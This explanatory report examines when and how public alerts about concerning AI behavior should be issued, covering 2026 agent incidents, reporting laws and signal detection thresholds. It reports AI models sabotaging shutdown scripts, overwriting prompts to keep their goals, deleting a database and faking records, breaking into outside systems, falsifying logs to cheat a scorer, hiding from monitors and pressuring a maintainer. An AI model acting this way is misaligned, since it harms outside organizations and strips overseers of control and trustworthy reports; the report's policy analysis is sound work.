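# Public alerts about concerning AI behavior: thresholds, false alarms and credibility

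## What a public alert about an AI model is

A public alert is a dated public statement, addressed to people who can act, that a named danger may require action now. Tsunami centers, health agencies and cybersecurity agencies routinely issue such statements. AI has no settled equivalent, even though evaluators keep finding models that deceive their operators, break limits or act without permission.

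The models discussed here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which can write code, answer scientific questions and hold a conversation. An agent is a frontier model equipped with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task on its own rather than only respond to questions. An evaluation is a structured test in which researchers place a model in a prepared setting and record its behavior. Some evaluations measure capability, such as whether the model can break into a particular server. Others examine conduct, such as what the model does when its instructions forbid the quickest way to reach its goal. An independent monitor is a body outside the developer that runs such tests, or watches models in use, and can publish its findings.

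### The behaviors that worry evaluators

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, collects examples from laboratories and ordinary use. In one example of deception, from 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a code freeze, when it had explicit instructions to change nothing. It then generated more than 4,000 fake user records, which masked the deletion, and falsely told its operator that the change could not be rolled back.

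Scheming means secretly pursuing a goal while appearing to comply. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus found a new system prompt (the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves) that would have replaced its goals. It overwrote the new prompt to restore its old goals and added an instruction to its future self never to let anyone change them.

The best-known test of resistance to shutdown comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit evaluator. Palisade gave models a task in a sealed-off computing environment and set a script to shut the environment down partway through. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. Sabotage became rarer when Palisade told the models more clearly that shutdown took priority, but some models still sabotaged the script. The clearest case of AI gaining unauthorized access occurred in mid-2026, when agents being tested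 at OpenAI got around network restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

These labels describe conduct and do not establish motive. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify the database deletion as deception, self-preservation and scheming, which is a lot to infer from one episode. A system rewarded in training for finishing tasks and passing checks might produce fake records only to pass the next check.

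### Words for what has happened and what might

During the Cold War, US intelligence analysts listed developments that might precede an attack, such as force deployments and buildups of military equipment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this method to AI and borrow its two key terms. An indicator is a behavior identified in advance as worth watching for, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behavior, unauthorized resource acquisition, goal misgeneralization (competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training) and gradual drift away from safety training.

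They report that all seven have already appeared in experiments or in deployed products. They also write that there is not yet hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control, meaning a state in which operators can no longer prevent or reverse what a system does. Both statements can be true, because an indication shows that a behavior happened but not whether it leads to anything dangerous. Analysts treat tanks massing at a border as a warning because wars have started that way before, but nobody has a comparable record for models that disable shutdown scripts.

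*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, classifies events by harm. It defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. It defines an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

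The Hugging Face breach shows why these terms need care, because it was both a modest incident and a near miss for something worse. Perset and Aranda treat financial and reputational damage to organizations as harm to property, so the breach probably qualifies as an incident. But *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), by a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), puts it among events that caused no consequential harm and are easy to dismiss for that reason. A register that logs only harm would record the incident but omit the near miss, which is the part relevant to an alert.

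### What an alert is not

Researchers write a paper to argue that something is true, and they publish it when they have finished it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, for example, propose a scale of warning levels but expressly decline to say which level applies today.

An incident report goes to a regulator, and the public may never see it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53, which includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) breaks the design of such systems into seven dimensions, including who submits and receives reports, how far reporting is compulsory and whether reporters stay anonymous. Public warnings could fit only under the seventh, which covers what happens after a report arrives.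 *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a clearinghouse, which it calls an early warning system, to carry information between developers, US agencies and other companies. This might work well because the recipients can act on the information, but it would not alert the public.

A system card is the document a developer publishes alongside a model to describe the model's tests and their results. Stix and colleagues note that some system cards discuss loss of control. But developers publish system cards according to the release schedule, and a worrying result appears among many reassuring ones, with no notice to customers that it matters now.

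A safety rating grades its subjects on a standing scale. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for instance, sorts governance arrangements into tiers and checks, among other things, whether official AI risk advisories are available to the public. A poor grade can remain in place for years even if nothing has happened.

Some warnings are about AI in general. In September 2026, the Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) reported the view of an engineer who had recently left Google DeepMind that it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's eradication by AI. Whatever its merits, this statement identifies no model or event and gives readers nothing new to do.

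Some documents, such as open letters, are harder to classify. The 2025 call by Nobel laureates and others for binding international "red lines" on AI development has a date, an audience of governments and a demand, but it is advocacy rather than an alert because it doesn't identify a particular new danger. An open letter would be an alert if it identified a specific model, described what the model had done and asked its users to cut off a particular kind of access.

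A blog post reporting one odd transcript is not a public alert unless it also says who is in danger and what they should do. The transcript is a possible indication of concerning behavior, and readers usually can't tell whether the user coaxed the model into it or left out part of the exchange. A careful author would rarely issue an alert based on one transcript.

The hardest case is a brief on the Hugging Face breach, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published on 21 September 2026. The Panel treated the breach as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one possible route to losing control of AI. It did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control is, and it made no recommendations. By that description, the brief is an assessment. The Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors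 for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), goes further and quotes a Panel member as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones." The UN's news service then reported the brief as a call for action, in a story that Global Issues (2026) reprinted as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance*. Much of the Panel's audience therefore received something close to an alert, although no one had clearly decided to issue one.

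### From signal to response

An alert comes late in a process. Someone notices a signal, someone assesses what it means, and someone decides whether to warn. If they issue a warning, the audience responds, and someone later reviews whether the warning was right. Each step can fail independently of the others.

Concerning AI behavior can go unnoticed both in laboratory tests and in real use. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 practitioners from fields including AI security and open-source intelligence, describes a gap between the two. In its example, an Amazon Web Services coding agent was given a routine bug fix in December 2025 but deleted and rebuilt the whole production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Outsiders cannot see many of the most revealing records, such as developers' internal logs. According to the *International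 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape detection before release. Developers also miss signals. OpenAI took several days to realize that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion, according to the former CISA head.

Assessment fails when relevant information is held separately and no one combines it. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, US agencies held separate reports about flight schools and about known Al Qaeda operatives entering the country. Assessment can also fail when the evidence is misread. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the UN Panel mistook a failure of corporate oversight for a failure of model alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the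 goals its makers intend. They and the Panel differ partly in emphasis, since the Panel's own press release gives neglected cybersecurity as the "default interpretation." But the diagnosis matters because it determines who should be warned. If Tucker and colleagues are right, the people to warn are regulators and company boards, and an alert that leads people to study training methods instead is misdirected.

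Decision-makers can fail to act on a correct assessment. In 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor warned that cold weather could compromise the O-rings, the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, but the launch went ahead. The former CISA head, who cites this case, thinks institutions discount such evidence because acting on it looks costly or alarmist, and proposes a weekly AI risks council that would report its findings to one accountable White House official. Because those findings would be classified, the council might improve government decisions without informing the public.

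The best evidence on the message and the response comes from natural disasters. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) reviews decades of research in which delivering a warning was rarely enough to make people protect themselves; the warning also had to be specific, credible and clear. Someone who hears a tsunami siren can walk uphill, but someone who reads that a model resists shutdown has no obvious way to respond. Few people can do anything useful, mainly those at the developer, cloud companies, large customers and regulators. Even among these groups, the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organization, finds that no one is clearly responsible for responding to specific kinds of AI-powered threat.

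Review is the step people most easily skip. A false alarm is an alert about a danger that turns out not to have been present. A miss is a real danger for which nobody issued an alert in time. A reviewer can't identify a false alarm just by waiting to see whether harm follows, because an alert may prevent harm by prompting a developer to repair a real flaw. The reviewer has to examine the model and find out whether it had the flaw when the alert was issued.

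### Who could issue one

Government institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have official standing. In *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, however, the Federation of American Scientists judges the US center too poorly resourced to monitor the most advanced threats. Nonprofit evaluators, such as METR (which investigated the Hugging Face breach) and Apollo Research, can test models and publish results as far as developers give them access. Expert panels can reach heads of government, but the UN Panel's mandate limits it to "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports. Incident databases and similar projects can reveal patterns across many cases. For example, the Loss of Control Observatory at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience looks for patterns in transcripts that users share online. Developers, who have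 the most to lose from publishing evidence, usually hold most of it.

### The central difficulty

Any of these bodies would need a threshold, meaning the strength of evidence or the level of danger at which it issues an alert. A monitor that issued an alert at the first sign of each of the seven indicators would have issued seven by February 2026, some of them based on experiments that put nobody at risk. It would have had no new kind of alert to issue that summer. A monitor that waited for serious harm would have stayed silent throughout the Hugging Face breach, and would have done so even if the agents had been heading toward something much worse.

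For evidence of a given quality, lowering the threshold for an alert reduces misses but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem for policymakers, the "evidence dilemma," in which early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. An alert is easier to take back than a law, which is a reason to issue one on weaker evidence than a law would need. How much weaker depends on how much harm false alarms and misses each do.

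## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the rules for reporting them

In the first seven months of 2026, AI agents being tested acted against outside companies and members of the public several times. The organizations running the tests often found out late, and the public usually found out even later. The Hugging Face breach is the best documented case.

### Two months of signs before the Hugging Face breach

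The agents that entered Hugging Face had been breaking rules for about two months. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the rule-breaking to training runs for research models that the company did not plan to release. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and, in many exercises, without internet access. On May 12 one agent left a note for the others in a shared internal service, and by May 26 an agent had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May.

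Its observations apparently never reached the people who needed them. On July 4 heavy agent traffic crashed the shared service, and the next day OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders handling it did not know about the messages, so they had the service repaired and let tests of the models' hacking ability resume. By July 8 the agents had a new message board. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

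Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) a few days later, on July 16. The company told users that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and advised them to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible. Even so, this notice comes closer to a public alert than anything else published about the summer's incidents, because it gave a specific group of people advice while acting on it could still help them.

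Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face went public. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed its role on July 21. Also on July 20, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), about a different internal model. It had paused access to that model after seeing kinds of failure that its tests had not caught.

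*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the fullest outside account, appeared on August 26 and reported on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Once it was under way, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task.

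The agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI had given them 898 hacking problems, including 198 that its models had never solved, and nearly all the problems discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents were trying to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the automated scorer worked. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not a human reader.

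These findings change what a warning would need to cover. Hugging Face had warned of a break-in by an unknown attacker, and its users could respond by changing their credentials. The August investigation revealed that hundreds of agents meant to work alone would take up a shared project they recognized as wrong. Changing credentials does not address that problem, which affects anyone who runs many agents at once. But the investigators looked mostly at July 7 to 13, and the public has only OpenAI's account of what its staff saw in May and what they did about it.

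OpenAI now calls the breach a "warning shot" and admits that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. It had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, but had not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it uses now would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI has also changed its rule for the most severe internal alerts, so that staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

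### Incidents that surfaced because someone went looking

Anthropic started searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it open. The company identified all three incidents by July 24, tried to contact the affected organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. By then it had reached only two of the organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

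In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and a Claude model reviewed those and found no other cases as severe.

Anthropic also revised its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models said they believed that their targets were simulated. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias toward that belief, despite considerable evidence against it, and had acted recklessly. It now says that its claims about what the models believed were too strong, and that the wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. Within a week Anthropic could say what had happened in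 the incidents it had found, but not why. A monitor in the same position could report the events at once and leave the cause open.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own that same week. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations between July 25 and 28. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, and the institute ended every run within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

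AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so they had not escaped. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which dates AISI's report to August 4, separates the case from Anthropic's own incidents for the same reason. A reporting rule that applied only when an agent got out of its test environment would have missed this case, even though AISI says it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

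The public was the last to learn about the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a volunteer-edited programming site, as a message board during May and June. Two outside researchers searching for unauthorized AI behavior discovered this in late August. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits, trading tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the total at roughly 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

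The researchers published their report on September 4. OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day but did not say when it had found out. Unnamed employees had told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, though OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The researchers inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down, because the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or entities with links to OpenAI visited the wiki. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

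There may be more such cases. By September 10, volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites (Axios, *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026). Most finds were a handful of posts, much of the evidence had not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers usually could not tell which company had run the agents.

| Incident | When it happened | When the organization running the agents recognized it | When the public learned | From first event to public | From recognition to public |
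|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | From July 11 | July 20 | July 16 (from Hugging Face); July 21 (from OpenAI) | 5 days; 10 days | 1 day |
| Three Anthropic incidents | Earliest in April | July 24 | July 30 | 3 to 4 months | 6 days |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | After August 31 | At least 7 months | Unclear |
| AISI hacking exercise | July 25–28 | July 28 | August 4 | 10 days | 7 days |
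| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | May to June | Unclear | September 4 | 3 to 4 months | Weeks, according to unnamed employees |

Most of the long delays came before anyone at the responsible organization understood what had happened. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each published within about a week of recognizing the July incidents, and Anthropic did the same for the older incidents it found that month. Searching earlier would have let Anthropic publish months sooner, while a stricter publication deadline would have saved a few days in these cases.

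The wiki is the exception, and the silence about it mattered more because the agents had finished there before the Hugging Face attack began. A notice in June that agents were coordinating on outside websites and hiding from their monitors would not have warned Hugging Face that it was about to become a target. But it might have prompted Anthropic to search its records a month earlier, and OpenAI's own security leaders would have had a reason to ask about message boards when the shared service crashed on July 4.

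### What California's law covers

California was the first US state to pass a law on frontier models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident," a term that covers four situations:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
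- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count inside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior."

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

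A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency. Members of the public can also file reports, but the law exempts incident reports from California's public records act, so residents can't obtain them through a records request.

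The Hugging Face breach fits the law's description of dangerous conduct quite closely, since it was a cyberattack that no human directed. But it falls outside the first three categories, because nobody died or was injured and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

The fourth category is harder to apply. It is the only one with an exclusion for evaluations, and the exclusion covers only those designed to draw out deception against the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring whether its models could exploit flaws in software. It therefore could not safely rely on the exclusion. It would have had two better arguments. The agents directed their falsified records at an automated scorer, which may or may not count as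 deceiving the developer, and someone would still have to show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. KQED's conclusion that the law did not require a report may well be right, but because of these arguments rather than the exclusion.

The same category gives odd results for the other incidents. The most elaborate deception of the summer probably falls outside it, because AISI's agents deceived a software maintainer rather than a frontier developer. The agents on the wiki did much less damage but came closer to meeting the definition, because they shared ways to hide from OpenAI's own monitors. OpenAI would have been the first to judge, in private, whether that demonstrated a materially greater chance of catastrophe.

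Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events, and called on lawmakers to expand them. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work is unfinished.

SB 53 has one provision that could pick up early signs. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The models behind the Hugging Face breach were in internal use. But these summaries are also confidential, and a quarterly schedule is slow when only two months passed between the first message and the break-in.

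### What European law covers

The European Union's AI Act also relies mainly on reports to an authority. Companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which can be harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or harm to property or the environment.

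Hugging Face could argue that the break-in counts as serious harm to property because it had to rebuild compromised machines. The wiki is harder to classify. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. OpenAI reported it anyway. On September 7 the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when. If the report arrived before September 4, the rules allowed European officials to know about the wiki while the public did not.

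The Act has a second route that does not depend on the developer. Under *Article 90*, in the European Commission's published text, a scientific panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic risk. The panel has 60 experts, appointed on June 1, 2026, and decides by simple majority. Its alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter.

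This wording requires only suspicion, a much lower threshold than harm, so the panel could have acted on the behavior that OpenAI's team saw in late May if anyone had told it. The panel may gather information on its own initiative, but it can't suspect a model of behavior that only the developer has seen. By August, though, it had several published reports to work from.

The panel sends a qualified alert to the AI Office, and Article 90 does not require anyone to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't conclude from the lack of a published alert that the panel has never issued one. Under the article, the Commission "may" exercise its powers after an alert, but it doesn't have to.

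The Commission has other ways to act on the summer's incidents. On December 4, 2026, nearly five months after Hugging Face's disclosure, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. An investigation can establish fault and lead to a penalty, but it comes too late to serve as an alert.

### Voluntary promises

When Nolan reported on the wiki, OpenAI defended itself by saying that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways. It promised to publish its own framework within weeks. The defense has some merit, since the wiki is hard to fit into either law. But OpenAI didn't need a standard to answer the two members of Congress who had written to it after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused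 to answer.

Anthropic has said that it will regularly publish what it learns about model behavior, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Such criteria could be more sensitive than any statute because a company knows its own systems, but the company can also revise them whenever they become inconvenient.

Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. The signers promise to share alerts about serious incidents across organizations. If they keep that promise, the next company in OpenAI's position might warn its competitors in June instead of July. But the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign it.

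### Testing the criteria on ten incidents

Shortly before the summer's incidents, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether reporting criteria catch the cases they are meant to catch. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, they drew on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields to build a framework of eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response, then tested it on ten incidents.

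An assessor applies the criteria in order. The first is whether AI was a cause of the incident, and the second is whether the incident falls within the framework's scope, since some legal regimes exclude military uses. The third is whether the incident involves help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights or loss of developer control, which call for immediate escalation even if no harm has occurred. The fourth is whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case the assessor treats them as a group. The fifth is the type and severity of harm. The sixth is whether containment requires international coordination, the seventh is whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and the eighth is whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that exists elsewhere.

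Each incident ends with one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. Authorities send these alerts to one another, so they too differ from public alerts.

Five of the ten incidents led to escalation: a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude, the mass production of sexualized deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a group of Russian influence operations, and a network of websites built to feed propaganda into AI training data. Two led to an alert: an exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The researchers' framework discarded the remaining three. In an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, nobody had confirmed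 that AI played a part. Military targeting systems were out of scope. In the last case, OpenAI allegedly failed to tell the authorities about violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, but AI had not caused the attack.

From this exercise Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead existing rules to miss incidents.

The problem most relevant to AI agents is that the rules require confirmed harm before a report, even when the purpose is to prevent harm. A developer may see its model give someone dangerous help and never learn what that person did next. Gomez and colleagues would escalate before harm occurs if severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, there is little time to intervene, and no single organization can see both the cause and the result. They cite the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report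 even a single case of smallpox. They find only one trigger in SB 53 that doesn't require confirmed harm, which covers a model deceiving its developer.

The rules also assess each incident separately. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Each image might be rated a moderate harm, even though millions together are severe. DORA, the EU's rules for financial firms, already requires companies to combine technical incidents that share a root cause.

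Some thresholds are also impossible to test in practice. Before a developer can report an infringement of fundamental rights under the EU Act, it has to list every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe it and find a sign of that in its own data. SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear, but a breach that did documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both. DORA uses several lower thresholds, such as an outage of more than 24 hours or an effect on more than 10% of users.

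Finally, the rules are written for events with a beginning and an end, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A reporting rule triggered by such harm would be triggered all the time, which Gomez and colleagues concede would make it meaningless. They suggest measuring a normal rate and reporting unusual changes from it, as banks do with fraud. This would require agreed definitions and continuous data, neither of which exists yet.

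The incidents of summer 2026 are a further test, because Gomez and colleagues assessed the law as it stood in April. Under their framework, the Hugging Face breach would probably have been escalated at once as a loss of developer control. The wiki might have counted as a near miss on its own. An assessor who also knew about the messages inside OpenAI would have grouped them with the wiki under the fourth criterion, and together they would have looked far more serious than either did alone. But that assessor would have had to work at OpenAI. Gomez and colleagues call this concentration of early signs inside developers "detection asymmetry" and treat it as a reason to make reporting mandatory.

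Their exercise is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of the framework's accuracy. The people who designed the criteria also applied them, and no one independently judged which incidents deserved escalation. More importantly, they tested ten notable cases and no routine malfunctions, so the results can't show how many trivial incidents the broader criteria would let through, which is what defenders of narrow triggers worry about.

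### The case for narrow triggers

SB 53 carries civil penalties for failing to report, so developers need to know when the duty applies. A threshold set in deaths or dollars is fairly clear, but what counts as "concerning behavior" is open to dispute, as Anthropic's two explanations for the same three incidents show. Under a vague rule, a cautious company would report everything and a less cautious one would decide that nothing qualified, so the reports would reflect companies' legal judgments more than their models' behavior.

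Reporting also takes work, and lawmakers have to decide who should do it. The California Legislature stated in SB 53 that it wanted to balance the technology's benefits against its risks and to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch." Part of the reason was political. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the earlier bill in 2024, and KQED reports that Wiener's second attempt passed only after changes to overcome industry opposition, so a broader reporting trigger might not have become law.

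The authority that receives the reports has limits as well. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report that a developer submits, and a loose reporting criterion could overwhelm it. The first pass of Anthropic's wider search, which looked only for signs of internet access, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, though only four incidents mattered. Nobody proposes sending raw flags to a regulator, but every developer would need a way to cut millions of flags down to a few reports. If the rule doesn't specify one, each company will invent its own.

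These are good reasons to keep a trigger specific, but weaker reasons to limit it to deaths or a billion dollars in damage, because a trigger can be specific without requiring harm. For example, a law could require a report whenever an agent enters an outside organization's systems without permission. A developer can establish whether that happened without settling what the agent believed or estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Such events also seem rare enough for an authority to handle. This rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach and all four of Anthropic's incidents.

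It would not have covered the wiki, which anyone may edit, or the messages that OpenAI's team saw in May. Those were the signs that came early enough to help Hugging Face. A rule covering them would have to apply when agents coordinate without permission or hide from their monitors, and some of the resulting reports would turn out to describe nothing dangerous.

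## Setting a threshold: false alarms, misses and their costs

A monitor can use signal detection theory to work out how many false alarms to accept in order to catch real dangers early. Engineers developed the theory in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists and doctors later adopted it for yes-or-no judgments based on uncertain evidence.

### Two groups that overlap

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains the theory with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In its illustration, healthy eyes have pressures between 0 and 40 units, and diseased eyes have pressures between 10 and 50. A reading of 45 can only come from a diseased eye and a reading of 5 only from a healthy one, but a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 or above will catch most of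 the diseased eyes, miss those below 30 and wrongly diagnose some healthy eyes.

The hit rate is the share of diseased eyes that the doctor diagnoses. The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy eyes that the doctor wrongly diagnoses as diseased. (Weather forecasters often use the same term for the share of warnings that prove false, which is a different number.) Both rates rise if the doctor lowers the threshold to 20 and fall if the doctor raises it to 35. No threshold eliminates both misses and false alarms, because the two groups' measurements overlap.

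An independent monitor of AI models has the same problem. Some models that cheat on a test are harmless outside it, and some dangerous models may behave well because they detect that they are being tested. The monitor can move its threshold or look for better evidence, but only better evidence reduces one kind of error without increasing the other.

Breast cancer screening shows the difference between lowering a threshold and making a diagnosis more accurate. In an example from Swets and colleagues, a clinic that follows up whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5% has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2% raises the hit rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 50%. In an experiment they also describe, researchers gave general radiologists a checklist of features to rate and a computed probability of cancer for each case. At a false-alarm rate of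 20%, the radiologists' hit rate rose from 67% to 80%, so they found more cancers without alarming more healthy women.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold produces a curve. Changing the threshold moves a monitor along this curve, while better evidence raises the whole curve. An outsider who knows only how often two monitors issue alerts can't tell whether one is more accurate or just uses a different threshold.

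In the 1970s, the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks. Their false-alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%. Some bases were much more accurate than others, but the technicians also used very different thresholds, which nobody controlled. AI evaluators who each decide privately what counts as alarming might differ just as much.

### Why most alerts can be false

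A rule with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alerts when real dangers are rare. Suppose a hypothetical monitor examines 1,000 signals a year, meaning reports of odd behavior that might point to a danger, and 10 of them are real. Its rule has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The monitor issues 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones (5% of the 990 harmless signals), so only about 15% of its alerts are true. This share is the rule's precision.

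Now suppose the monitor adopts a stricter rule, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. It issues 6 true alerts and about 5 false ones, so precision rises to about 55%. But it misses 4 dangers instead of 1. One detector could produce roughly both pairs of rates at different thresholds, so the monitor hasn't become any better at recognizing danger.

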